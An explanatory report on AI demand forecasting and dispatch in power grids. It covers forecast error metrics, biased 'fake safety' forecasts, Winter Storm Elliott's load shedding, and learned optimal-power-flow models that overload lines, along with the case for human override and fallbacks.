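# AI that forecasts demand and allocates capacity in power grids and other networks: how it fails, emergency supply cut-offs and the safety case for human override

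## How power, communications and transport networks match demand to capacity

Power grids, communications networks and transport systems all have to meet demand that changes from minute to minute with capacity that is mostly fixed. Their operators forecast demand, prepare capacity to meet it, and decide who waits or goes without when there is too little. They have used computers for this work for decades, and more recently have added learned models, which are programs fitted to data instead of built from rules that an engineer wrote. These models already produce many of the forecasts, and a few now suggest how to respond to them. The margin for error is smallest in power grids, where operators have the least time to correct a mistake.

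### Supply, demand and frequency

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power plants and batteries must deliver electricity in the same second that customers draw it. The total that customers draw is called the load, a word engineers also use for a single large site such as a factory or data centre. Most of the load is unscheduled, so operators adjust the supply to match it. Two American operators have written at some length about how they do this and about the role of AI. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, directs the grid that carries about 90% of the state's load. PJM Interconnection does the same for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, an area with more than 67 million people.

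A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches load. In North America the current alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz), in step with the heavy rotors of large power plants. If load exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the rotors' motion, so they slow down and the frequency drops. It drops faster when the shortfall is larger or when less heavy machinery is turning. If supply exceeds load, the frequency rises. If it strays too far in either direction, relays disconnect power plants to protect them from damage, which worsens the shortage when supply is already short. PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026) describes a control standard meant to keep frequency within a set band to prevent instability and the unplanned disconnection of load or generation.

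Grid operators stop a falling frequency with reserve, which is generating capacity, or demand that customers can reduce, held ready in case the forecast is wrong or equipment fails. Some of it must respond immediately when a generator drops out, and *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) explains that ERCOT keeps a running total of this capacity. The total includes plants running below full output, whose governors raise their power as the frequency falls, and large customers who have agreed to relays that cut their supply automatically at a threshold of 59.7 hertz or higher. If the total falls below 3,000 megawatts, ERCOT can call on further customers under contract to use less.

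Reserves that take longer to start cover shortfalls that develop more slowly. *System Operations Update* (Woodfin, 2026) lists four occasions in November and December 2025 when ERCOT called up offline plants it held in reserve, for between about 740 and 1,510 megawatts at the peak. All four began between 4:30 and 5 in the afternoon. ERCOT called up the plants because the grid needed more output within half an hour, not because of a breakdown. The grid often has this need when solar power fades and people come home.

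### From forecast to dispatch

Reserve costs money and a large plant can need hours to start, so operators have to act on forecasts. They use forecasts for two main decisions. In commitment, they choose which plants to start up, usually a day ahead. In dispatch, they tell running plants how much to produce, and they update these instructions every few minutes. According to slides explaining its methods, PJM (2023) uses the load forecast for both decisions, and also to help staff decide when a plant or power line can go out of service for repairs. The exception is the day-ahead market, which uses the demand that buyers bid.

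Different decisions need forecasts that cover different periods. PJM's hourly forecast looks seven days ahead and is updated every hour. A second forecast covers the next six hours in five-minute steps, and PJM makes it by running a smooth curve from the latest measured loads into the hourly forecast. It is used mainly in the dispatch program, which selects the cheapest mix of plants whose output the transmission lines can carry. Planners use a separate 20-year forecast for new lines and for the auctions that pay plants to be available.

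According to PJM's *Load Forecasting*, forecasters aim to keep the coming week's projections within 3% of actual use. PJM's summer peak is now around 154,000 megawatts, so a 3% error at the peak is about 4,600 megawatts, the output of several large power stations. On the hottest days, PJM's load changes by about 2,600 megawatts for each degree Fahrenheit, so a temperature forecast that is off by two degrees can by itself cause forecasters to miss the target. ERCOT tracks net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. Its goal is an average day-ahead error of no more than 4,000 megawatts, and Woodfin reported that it was meeting this goal.

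A demand forecast that is too high makes customers pay to keep unneeded plants on standby, but one that is too low can leave the grid short of reserve in an emergency. Operators have less spare capacity to cover a low forecast than they used to. In its summer outlook, PJM (2026) expected to run reliably but warned that operating reserve margins were tightening because data centres were adding load faster than developers were adding generation.

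### Networks that can make demand wait

Communications networks handle excess demand differently, by delaying or refusing it. When more data arrives at a router than the outgoing line can carry, the router holds the surplus packets in memory, usually for a few thousandths of a second. If the memory fills, the router drops packets, and the sending computers detect the loss, resend them and slow down. A telephone exchange with no free circuits refuses the next call. Users get worse service, which can be very serious for an emergency call, but the overload does not by itself damage the equipment or bring down the rest of the network.

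Railways and air traffic managers limit demand by holding trains and aircraft in place. A signal keeps a train out of the next stretch of track until the train ahead has cleared it. When a storm halves the number of landings an airport can handle, traffic managers keep flights on the ground at their departure airports, because an aircraft already in the air is burning fuel and cannot wait for long. A stationary train or a parked aircraft is in a safe state, a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm, so the delay gives people time to think, although it is expensive.

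A power grid has no queue for surplus demand. Batteries can meet some of it, and Butler counts almost 20,000 megawatts of installed storage in the ERCOT region, against a record peak demand of about 85,500. But batteries often run down within a few hours. Some customers can also postpone their use. A brochure by PJM (2026) describes trials in which software from Emerald AI slows the computing in a data centre when the grid is under strain, which is about as close as electricity comes to a queue. If these measures are not enough, some customers have to go without power.

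### How much authority a learned model has

Learned models can enter this chain at several points, and their effect depends on how much authority they have as well as how accurate they are. A model with the least authority only displays a number or a warning. With more authority, it recommends an action, which happens only if a person agrees. At the next level, it acts unless somebody vetoes the action in time, and at the highest it acts alone. The largest jump is from recommending to acting unless vetoed, because the action then goes ahead even if the operator is too busy to respond.

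Most grid operators do not use AI in daily operations. *AI for the Grid*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% for daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises them.

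ERCOT's own tools fit that pattern. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two in use, one that predicts how much energy the system's batteries will hold and one that predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, such as cryptocurrency mines, which switch off when power is expensive. Both look two hours, a day and a week ahead. They retrain every day on the previous ten days of data and average the results of several kinds of model, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. In a typical week the battery forecast was off by 6.2% on average and the flexible-load forecast by 6.6%, but the flexible-load error rose to 16%, or about 450 megawatts, in the early evening, the same hours when ERCOT had to call up its slower reserve. Woodfin reported in February 2026 that both forecasts had informed staff's "general operational awareness" since June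 2025 and that staff were still tuning them. He classed the cryptocurrency forecast as a statistical model rather than machine learning.

PJM's load forecast is harder to classify, because it nominally only informs dispatchers but takes effect unless they change it. The hourly forecast, one of the company's first uses of machine learning, comes from a set of neural networks and programs that search for similar past days. Dispatchers adjust it throughout their shift, and the result goes into the dispatch program, where it helps to set how much power the plants will produce. A forecasting model can therefore have more authority than its label suggests, depending on which systems use its output. People also don't always notice when a dispatch program is working from bad numbers. ERCOT traces most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to faulty inputs to its own dispatch program, and some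 could go undetected for more than six months under the existing rule-based checks. It is developing a machine-learning detector to find them sooner.

Tools that recommend actions to operators are mostly prototypes or do not use machine learning. PJM has software that searches every 15 minutes for ways to reroute power by opening and closing switches, but PJM and the owners of the lines decide whether to act. The brochure does not describe the software as a learned model. Researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, are building a language-model assistant for control rooms. In an example from Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, the assistant sorts through many alarms, detects that frequency is falling, and asks the operator to approve or reject a change in the plants' output. ERCOT's review describes a possible future use of language models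 to recommend load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. It also warns that such models lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to the physics of a grid.

*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 windstorm that took out 16 transmission elements at once, when PJM's tools and procedures were designed for a single failure and a single overloaded line. PJM researchers later designed a method that calculates the least load that must be shed and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would have to verify any such plan before sending it out.

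Poor predictions were seldom the reason PJM abandoned a trial. One model forecast power flows to and from neighbouring grids exceptionally well on some connections, but PJM dropped it for lack of staff to maintain it. Another detected unusual patterns in local load as a storm crossed the region, but gave operators no guidance on how to respond. A third, meant to identify new equipment about to go live, needed so much preparation of the text in each company's outage tickets that PJM left the job to people. Accuracy alone is evidently not enough for a model to be used in a control room, let alone given authority there.

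Models that act on their own are easier to find at the edges of the grid. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings. In RAND's model of a very cold week in Europe, this more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. In Germany, the utility Stadtwerk am See has worked on prototype AI controllers for its low-voltage network, which could curtail local generation to prevent congestion. Its head of grid operation, Jan Etzel, told NS Energy, in *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability*, that power flows had become too complex for people to oversee, let alone control. That is a serious argument for giving such models more authority, but the project tested its controllers only in simulation. RAND's simulations also give reason for caution. As more of the operators in its model grid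 had AI, the grid's overall performance began to decline, partly because operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves.

Even so, a committee of ERCOT's board unanimously approved a company-wide AI plan in April 2026. One of the plan's three generative AI projects for the year is a "Control Center Operations Assistant". The plan, which Tirupati (2026) presented to the committee in *Approval of the Company's Strategic Plan for AI*, does not specify how much authority the assistant will have. It includes an assessment by the consultancy KPMG, which rated ERCOT's management of data and AI at 1.6 out of 5 and described part of the problem as "AI ahead of guardrails". According to ERCOT's *General Session Minutes of the Technology and Security Committee Meeting* (2026), its industry peers scored lower. This is consistent with what one expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities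 turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why.

### Two kinds of off switch

The phrase "off switch" can mean two quite different things on a grid: cutting supply to customers, or taking authority away from the AI.

Cutting supply starts with curtailment, an order or automatic signal to draw less power, and ends with load shedding. ERCOT is building the Large Load Curtailment Manager to handle part of this process. Butler describes it as a way to send instructions to large sites, including data centres, when ERCOT expects tight conditions. The first version covers certain large loads that share a site with a power plant and fall under Texas Senate Bill 6.

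Switching off the AI leaves customers connected but changes who decides. A dispatcher may override a single output by rejecting or correcting it, or the control room may stop using the model and switch to its fallback, a simpler automatic or manual method. Walter and colleagues note that models often degrade gradually, which makes it hard for staff to tell when to switch to backup systems or retrain the model. Switching helps only if the fallback works under the conditions that made the model fail.

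Operators can shed load and turn off their learned models independently. They can shed load while every learned forecast keeps running, perhaps acting on one of those forecasts. On a mild afternoon, they could turn off all their learned models without any customer noticing, if the fallback was sound. The two actions are easy to confuse when the customer is a data centre, because cutting its power also stops any AI it is running. The grid is still disconnecting a customer, and this does not affect a forecasting model in the operator's own control room, which may be the one that got the demand wrong.

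## How learned demand forecasts work and fail

Demand for electricity is fairly easy to predict on an ordinary day, because people heat their homes, cook and work at much the same hours as they did last week. A learned model picks up these habits from past data. It has much less data on days when the weather or people's behaviour is unusual, and the grid often has little spare capacity on those days.

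### From past load to a forecast

A short-term load forecaster usually works from recent load, a weather forecast and the calendar. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, tested several such models on data from California's grid. Each model predicted the load in each of the next 48 hours from the previous 240 hours of load, the hour and the day of the week. Some versions also used eight weather variables, such as temperature, humidity and sunshine. The timing of the weather data matters because buildings warm up and cool down slowly. In California, load followed temperature most closely after a delay of three hours, and sunshine after a delay of one hour.

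In training, the program repeatedly predicts load for past periods whose load is already known, measures its error, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce it. Developers hold back some recent weeks of data (30 days in Hong and Lee) and stop training when predictions for those weeks no longer improve, because the model would otherwise start to memorise its examples.

Engineers also fit simpler models to data. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies most of Tennessee, planned for the winter of 2022–23 using 24 regression equations, one for each hour of the day. TVA fitted them to three years of data, with temperatures from its five largest cities, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) report *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023).

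Some models produce a point forecast, a single number for each hour. Others produce quantiles, levels that demand should stay below with a stated probability. If the 0.9 quantile for 6 p.m. is 42,000 megawatts, the forecast probability that demand will stay below that level is 90%. An operator can schedule plants to meet the 0.5 quantile, or median, and use the higher quantiles to decide how much reserve to hold.

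The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, uses its past forecast errors to estimate the risk of a shortage. According to FERC, SPP's staff group earlier errors in load, wind and plant availability by the weather at the time. They then estimate how large a shortage could be, at several levels of likelihood, for every hour of the coming week. If supply looks tight, SPP starts its slowest plants early.

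### What the average error leaves out

The usual score for a load forecast is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For each hour, it takes the size of the miss, ignores whether the forecast was high or low, and divides by the actual load. It then averages over all n hours:

MAPE = (100 / n) × sum of |actual − forecast| / actual

A forecast of 39,200 megawatts against a load of 40,000 has an error of 2%. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is convenient for comparing grids of different sizes, but it treats a forecast that is 800 megawatts too low the same as one that is 800 too high. It even favours low forecasts slightly, because it divides by the actual load. Forecasting 30,000 megawatts when the load is 33,000 gives an error of 9.1%, while forecasting 33,000 when the load is 30,000 gives an error of 10%.

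Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, can charge more for an under-forecast. For a chosen quantile q:

- if demand exceeds the forecast, loss = q × (actual − forecast)
- otherwise, loss = (1 − q) × (forecast − actual)

With q at 0.9, a megawatt of under-forecast adds nine times as much to the loss as a megawatt of over-forecast. A model that minimises this loss learns to predict the level that demand exceeds one time in ten.

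Hong and Lee use the standard result that q should equal the operator's cost for a missing megawatt divided by the combined cost of a missing one and a spare one. They tried to estimate these costs from Californian market prices and found that yearly averages could put q below 0.5, which would favour forecasting low. Average prices leave out most of the cost of a blackout, so Hong and Lee add an explicit "reliability premium", which expresses the operator's caution as a number that others can inspect.

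Two models with the same average error can require very different amounts of reserve. Suppose demand peaks at 40,000 megawatts on each of 100 days. Model A is off by 800 megawatts every day, too high on half the days and too low on the other half. Model B is off by only 400 megawatts on 90 of the days, again evenly split, but on the other ten days, all very cold, it is 4,400 megawatts too low. Both models have an average error of 800 megawatts, or 2%. To meet demand on all 100 days, an operator needs 800 megawatts of reserve with model A and 4,400 with model B.

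The choice of model also depends on how many days the reserve has to cover. If it only has to cover 90 days out of 100, model B looks better because it needs just 400 megawatts.

Someone could also hide model B's weakness by adding 4,400 megawatts to every forecast, as in the last column below.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B plus 4,400 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (MAPE) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
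| Reserve needed to cover all 100 days | 800 MW | 4,400 MW | 0 MW |
| Average pinball loss at q = 0.9 | 400 MW | 576 MW | 396 MW |

The inflated model never falls short and needs no separate reserve. Its pinball loss is slightly better than model A's. But it still doesn't distinguish cold days from ordinary ones, and on most days the operator pays for at least 4,000 megawatts of unused generation.

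### Models that look safe because they predict high

Hong and Lee, who work at the company Gramm AI, found the same problem in real models. They used 84,498 hourly records from November 2023 to November 2025, covering five areas of the grid run by the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). They compared two main families of neural network. State-space models carry a running summary of the past forward from hour to hour, so they can process long histories with little computing. Transformers compare the parts of their input with one another directly, which takes more computing.

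In their main test, Hong and Lee imitated real use by training each model only on data from before the period it had to forecast. They trained it on the first 180 days, then had it make one forecast a day and retrained it every 90 days on all the data up to that point.

Hong and Lee found that adding weather data helped every model they tried it on, but by very different amounts. The 24-hour-ahead error of PowerMamba, a small state-space model, fell from 7.31% to 3.68%, the best result with weather data. The error of PatchTST, a transformer that processes each data series separately, fell only from 4.89% to 4.72%. Hong and Lee compared these results with a published error of 4.55% for CAISO's own forecast. CAISO's figure comes from a nine-day heat wave in July 2024, while PowerMamba's is an average over the whole test, so the comparison is weak evidence that PowerMamba would have beaten CAISO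 in the heat. A commercial service had an error of 2.65% in the same heat wave.

In a separate experiment, Hong and Lee retrained the weather-aware models with pinball loss at several quantiles. They measured the reserve each would need, as a percentage of its forecast, to cover 99.5% of its under-forecast errors. The reserve for a transformer called iTransformer fell from 28.7% to 13.8%, but much of it had moved into the forecast, which Hong and Lee call "fake safety". The model's forecasts went from 109 megawatts too high on average to 1,862 megawatts too high, and they were now too high 79% of the time. Its average error also became slightly worse.

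Their remedy was to penalise a model during training if its median forecast ran high too often or by too much. This worked fairly well for iTransformer, whose average excess fell to 456 megawatts while its reserve requirement rose only to 15.2%. It backfired with PowerMamba, whose forecasts were now too high 94% of the time, by 2,027 megawatts on average. PowerMamba also had the lowest reserve requirement in the experiment, at 7.4%, so anyone who judged the models by reserve alone would have picked it as the safest.

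The experiment also included a real pair of models like A and B. After the same treatment, two state-space models had average errors of 3.84% and 3.86%, but one needed a reserve of 17.5% and the other 12.8%. On a forecast of 30,000 megawatts, the difference is about 1,400 megawatts. Part of this difference is again due to bias, since the model that needed the larger reserve tended to predict low and the other high. Hong and Lee recommend always reporting the reserve requirement together with the average bias and the share of forecasts that were too high. That seems right, and it takes almost no extra work. Hong and Lee did not test any of the models in live operation.

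### What makes a forecast fail

Many failures come from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is used. Rare weather is the most familiar example. In severe cold, heat pumps need backup from electric resistance heaters, and FERC notes that hourly demand in homes with heat pumps can be up to four times as high at −10°F as at 32°F. Training data from mild winters covers only the warmer part of that range, where demand rises less steeply.

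Hong and Lee's Californian results suggest that averages can hide this risk too. Above 30°C, the average error was only 3.4% larger than usual, but the chance of a very large error rose at both ends of the temperature range.

A sound model will also fail if the weather forecast is wrong. A vice president of Duke Energy, the main utility in the Carolinas, told regulators that each degree of cold in winter adds 200 to 300 megawatts to its load (WRAL, *Was Duke Energy's forecasting accurate?*). Forecasters can separate weather errors from model errors with a backcast, which means rerunning the model with the weather that actually occurred. If the result is still wrong, the weather forecast was not the only problem. Developers can overestimate a model's accuracy by testing it on recorded weather, which is more accurate than the forecasts it will use in the control room.

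Bad sensor data causes a different kind of error, because the model's inputs are wrong even though the underlying patterns of demand have not changed. If a meter freezes at its last reading, demand looks flat while it is climbing. If a data link fails and the software fills the gap with zeros, a whole district seems to have switched off. Forecasts for the next few hours suffer most because they rely heavily on the latest measurements. Manipulated inputs can cause the same errors as faulty ones.

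California's grid operator sees only the power that customers draw from the grid, not what they get from the more than 17,000 megawatts of solar panels on their own premises. When a cloud passes over, these customers draw more from the grid and demand appears to jump. Hong and Lee tested whether giving one model a register of installed panels and batteries would improve its forecasts. The gains were small, and in one utility's area the forecasts got slightly worse. The register does not show how much power the panels are producing at a given moment.

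Abrupt changes in how people use a building are hard to forecast even in ordinary weather. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting*, point out that a trained model does not normally refer to individual past days, so it may forecast badly in a rare situation even if the archive of past data contains a close match. Their method leaves the original model unchanged and searches the archive for periods with similar recent load and a similar weather outlook. It then blends the load that followed those periods into the forecast.

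Zhou and colleagues tested this retrieval method on 31 buildings, with eight forecasting models and horizons of one to 18 hours. It improved the results in 90 of 96 comparisons. In their failure cases, the retrieved history made the forecast worse. Two periods with the same recent load can diverge if the weather ahead is different, as can two days with the same weather if the building is in use on only one of them. The method reduces these mistakes by matching both load and weather, but every match is approximate. It also cannot retrieve a situation that has never occurred, so it helps least with the most extreme events. However, staff can see which past days changed the forecast and judge whether they were a sensible comparison.

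Data centre load is hard to forecast because it depends on computing schedules. A large job can begin at 3 a.m. on a mild Sunday, hold the load nearly constant for days, and then stop almost at once. Forecasters can't predict this from the calendar or the weather, and the customer sets the schedule. FERC lists new loads that do not follow the usual patterns among the possible reasons for the poor forecasts in Winter Storm Elliott, but does not estimate how much of the error such loads caused. A couple of grid operators told the inquiry that they needed to know whether growth in their areas came from homes, factories or data centres. More historical data would help only a little, because past schedules are a poor guide to future ones. The more direct remedy is for data centre companies to share their plans with the grid operator.

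### Winter Storm Elliott

Several of these problems occurred together when Winter Storm Elliott spread across the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. The National Weather Service had warned of severe cold more than a week earlier, on 14 December. On 23 December, the temperature in Chattanooga, Tennessee, fell from 49°F to 7°F.

FERC examined eight grid operators' forecasts of peak demand on 23 and 24 December, made one to four days ahead. Only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was about 11.3% for 23 December and 8.5% for 24 December, although many of the operators normally aim for 3% or less. PJM, the largest of them, had missed its 3% target on only one day between 1 and 23 December, so there was little in its recent record to suggest a problem.

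PJM officials told Utility Dive that their models had under-forecast the peak by about 10%. The consultancy ScottMadden puts PJM's forecast 8,000 megawatts too low, which would be nearer 6%, and puts the error at around 10% for Duke Energy Carolinas, one of Duke's two companies in the region. The two PJM figures may refer to forecasts made at different times. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, and Louisville Gas and Electric–Kentucky Utilities had the smallest errors on 24 December. Both had added a margin to their forecasts to allow for error. This deliberate over-forecasting is quite different from fake safety, because the people using the forecasts knew about the margin. Both utilities still had to cut customers off during the storm.

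PJM's forecasts came partly from neural networks, while TVA's winter planning used regression. The inquiry did not sort the forecasts by type of model, but the explanations operators gave for their errors apply to any model that learns from past data. Most operators' models had only about three years of history, with few holiday weekends and almost no severe cold. Most operators also expected the holiday to reduce demand, and it did not. In one operator's area, the temperature was three standard deviations below normal December lows. Some operators corrected their forecasts by hand.

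Wrong temperatures were only part of the problem, because operators who ran backcasts with the correct temperatures found that their forecasts were still off. A Duke spokesman told WRAL that the company's last temperature forecast had been within a degree or two. At 200 to 300 megawatts per degree, an error of that size would explain at most 600 megawatts. Duke was looking into whether wind chill had raised demand further.

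Operators used the low forecasts to decide how many plants to start and how much power to buy. Many gas-fired plants had not arranged fuel in advance, and by the time operators called on them, no gas was available. The cold also disabled plants that operators had counted on. At the worst point, 90,500 megawatts of generation was unexpectedly out of service. PJM began 23 December expecting about 158,000 megawatts of available capacity for a load of 127,000. By the next morning, breakdowns and fuel shortages had removed about 46,000 megawatts.

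A grid that runs short normally buys from its neighbours, but this time most of them were short as well. PJM reduced its exports to protect its own customers and narrowly avoided cutting them off. TVA, Duke and the Kentucky utilities lost imports they were relying on. Early on 24 December the frequency across the eastern grid fell to 59.936 hertz, and FERC was concerned that losing another large plant could have made the grid unstable.

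During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, six utilities cut power to customers who had not agreed to interruptions, known as firm load. TVA had never ordered such a cut before. The figures below come from FERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023), a presentation of the inquiry's main findings.

| Grid operator | Largest cut | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| TVA | 3,000 MW | nearly 8 hours, over two days |
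| Duke Energy Carolinas and Duke Energy Progress | over 1,900 MW | about 3 hours |
| Louisville Gas and Electric–Kentucky Utilities | over 300 MW | about 4 hours |
| Dominion Energy South Carolina | 94 MW | 9 minutes |
| Santee Cooper | 86 MW | 17 minutes |

The controlled cuts totaled more than 5,400 megawatts, though not all at the same moment. Together they were the largest on record for the eastern grid.

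Whether better forecasts would have prevented Duke's cuts is disputed. Its vice president insisted that a more accurate forecast would not have helped, because the company needed to buy extra power on Christmas Eve morning. The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report of Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC* (2023) concludes that Duke significantly under-forecast its load and that this weakened its supply planning. Even with the low forecasts, Duke's plans showed its spare supply shrinking from the morning of 21 December, but the company did not respond adequately.

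Judging by the report's figures, both demand and supply seem to have been important. Duke's annual plan had allowed for a winter peak of 31,671 megawatts, plus a margin of 6,934 megawatts. Demand would have peaked at about 36,543 megawatts, 4,872 more than planned, at a time when 5,326 megawatts of Duke's generation was unavailable. The margin could have absorbed either problem alone, but not both. A better forecast could have given Duke a reason to look for more power two or three days earlier, when its neighbours had more to sell, though it could not have fixed a frozen plant.

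SPP's experience partly supports that reading. Its staff used their estimates of uncertainty to start slow-starting plants and secure gas before the storm, and SPP cut customers' supply by only 29 megawatts, to correct low voltage around Branson, Missouri. But it also had strong winds at first, with wind farms producing 17,900 megawatts on 22 December. Even so, it needed far more gas-fired capacity than it had arranged early.

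Duke also had trouble restoring power. Its software was supposed to rotate the cuts automatically so that no customer was without power for long, but it failed, and staff had to disconnect and reconnect customers manually. Duke Energy Carolinas ordered power restored at 10 a.m. on 24 December, but staff did not reconnect the last circuits until 3:45 p.m. In South Carolina, about 95,000 customers lost power, for just under three hours on average and more than ten in some cases. The report does not describe the software as a learned model, but its failure shows that a plan for short, shared cuts can depend on a single program.

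### When the forecast changes the data

A blackout also distorts the records that forecasters later learn from. A meter records the electricity that customers received, which during a cut is less than they wanted. The highest hourly load that Duke served on 24 December was 34,884 megawatts, between 6 and 7 a.m. The Office of Regulatory Staff reports that without the cuts and other reductions, the peak would have been an estimated 36,543 megawatts, between 8 and 9 a.m. By that estimate, the recorded peak was about 1,660 megawatts too low and two hours too early.

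A model retrained on the raw record would learn that demand levels off in extreme cold, when in fact it keeps rising. Extreme days are so rare that one bad example can strongly affect the model. Data from the hours after a cut are also misleading, because heaters that have been off all start together when the power returns.

Forecasters can add the missing demand back, and FERC used such estimates when it calculated the operators' errors. But nobody can measure how much electricity customers would have used if it had been available, and even voluntary reductions are hard to estimate. PJM first thought its emergency measures had lowered load by 7,400 megawatts, then found the true figure was about 3,500. If it had added the first estimate to its training data, the data would have overstated demand by almost 4,000 megawatts. Marking such hours in the data is a sensible precaution because it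 lets developers leave them out or test how much the corrections affect the model.

Customers can also change the outcome by reacting to a forecast. Large industrial customers in Texas have long paid transmission charges based on their use during the grid's monthly summer peaks, and many cut back when a peak seems likely. If enough do, the peak never arrives and an accurate warning looks like an over-forecast. A model retrained on that day's data may predict a lower peak the next time. Customers may then not cut back, and demand will exceed the forecast.

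Prices have a similar effect. A forecast of high demand tends to raise the price for the hours ahead, and cryptocurrency mines and other flexible customers may then switch off. ERCOT forecasts these loads separately, which helps keep their reactions from distorting the forecast for everyone else.

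## Learned systems that dispatch power or disconnect customers

In most control rooms, conventional software dispatches the power plants, and relays or staff disconnect customers. Researchers have trained models to do both jobs, mainly because the models are fast. A dispatch model usually learns to copy the conventional software's answers, while a disconnection model usually learns by trial and error in a simulated grid.

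### The cheapest dispatch that the grid can carry

Dispatch software finds the cheapest mix of plants that the lines can carry by solving a problem called optimal power flow (OPF). Each plant's cost depends on its output P and three fixed numbers, and the solver minimises the total:

total cost = sum over all plants of (c₂ × P² + c₁ × P + c₀)

The answer has to respect several constraints:

- **Power balance:** at every bus, a junction where lines, plants and customers connect, the power flowing in equals the power flowing out.
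- **Generator limits:** every plant stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- **Line limits:** no line carries more than its rating.

The full version, AC-OPF, also keeps voltages within limits. Its equations are nonlinear, and the solver has to start again whenever the load changes, which is slow on a large grid. Operators therefore often use an approximation called DC-OPF, which treats voltages as fixed and ignores the resistance of the lines. Despite its name, DC-OPF still describes an alternating-current grid. The flow on a line is then B × (θ₁ − θ₂), where B is a fixed property of the line and θ₁ and θ₂ are the phase angles of the voltage at its two ends.

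A neural network can learn to imitate the solver. Developers vary the load at each bus at random, run the solver on each variation, and save the loads and the solver's answers as examples. They then train the network to reduce the squared difference between its predicted plant outputs and the solver's. The network predicts the output of every plant but one, and the last plant makes up the difference between supply and demand. Once trained, the network produces its predictions in a single quick calculation. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared about a dozen such methods, and its plain network took less than half a millisecond to produce a DC dispatch for a mid-sized test grid.

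### How a small error overloads a line

The cheapest dispatch often fills at least one line to its limit, because cheap plants are rarely next to the customers who need their power. A small error in the wrong direction is then enough to overload the line.

Suppose plants in the west of a grid charge $20 per megawatt-hour, plants in the east charge $50, and the line between them can carry 500 megawatts. The load is 3,500 megawatts in the west and 1,500 in the east. The best dispatch is 4,000 megawatts from the west and 1,000 from the east, which fills the line. A neural network that predicts 4,020 and 980 has an average error of only 0.8%, but the line now carries 520 megawatts, 4% more than its limit. The hourly cost falls from $130,000 to $129,400, so a developer who checked only the average error and the cost would miss the overload.

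Liu and colleagues found the same thing on a test grid with 300 buses, where a simple linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost but broke the network's limits. Increasing the number of training examples from 1,000 to 35,000 generally improved the neural networks' predictions, but in the DC version it did not consistently reduce breaches of generator limits.

The errors also tend to be largest where they can do the most damage. In *LUMINA*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of graph neural network, which pass information between connected parts of the grid. Errors and breaches of grid limits were concentrated at high load, when the grid has the least room to spare. Errors also tended to be larger at buses with more connections (a moderate correlation of 0.51). Li and colleagues recommend checking these cases with a conventional solver and reporting the worst 5%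 and 1% of results for each operating condition.

### When the load and the limits change

Liu and colleagues trained their models on a standard test grid with 118 buses, 54 generators and 186 lines. They used 10,000 solved examples for training, 1,000 for deciding when to stop training and 1,000 for testing. They also tested the models, without retraining, under two kinds of distribution shift. In the first, the standard deviation of the random variation in load rose from 12% to 25%, while the operating limits stayed the same. In the second, the grid was heavily loaded and congested, and its operating limits also changed.

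The table compares a plain neural network with a method that corrects a neural network's prediction before using it. Both solve the DC version. Each overload figure is the overload on the worst line in each test case, averaged over all cases.

| | Ordinary conditions | More variable load | Heavy load, new limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network: prediction error | 0.711% | 1.455% | 78.020% |
| Plain network: worst-line overload | 0.9% | 2.5% | 145.7% |
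| Corrected prediction: error | 0.421% | 0.962% | 13.174% |
| Corrected prediction: worst-line overload | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrected prediction: cost above the optimum | 0.092% | 0.373% | 3.805% |

The plain network performed reasonably well with more variable load, but its dispatches under heavy load were useless. On average, the worst line would have carried almost two and a half times its rating. The dispatches also appeared to cost 29% less than the optimum, which was possible only because they broke the limits. In the AC version, a similar network's error rose from 0.306% to 87.063%.

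This was a harsh test, because the plain network received only the load at each bus and had no information about the new limits. But limits also change on real grids, for example when a line is out for repair, so a dispatch model that cannot account for them is not ready for use.

The corrected method still worked because it used the new limits directly. Its correction step, called projection, takes the network's prediction and searches for the closest dispatch that satisfies the power balance, generator limits and line limits that apply at that moment. The closest dispatch is the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between corrected and predicted output across all plants. Projection took about 7 milliseconds per case under heavy load, against less than half a millisecond for the plain network. Because it looks for the closest allowed dispatch rather than the cheapest, a poor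 prediction still costs money.

For the AC version, Liu and colleagues tested a repair method that checks the neural network's answer and calls a full solver if the answer breaks a limit. This method matched the optimum even under heavy load, but it took 600 milliseconds per case. The neural network contributed little to this result, since every case in the tests under ordinary conditions failed the check and went to the solver.

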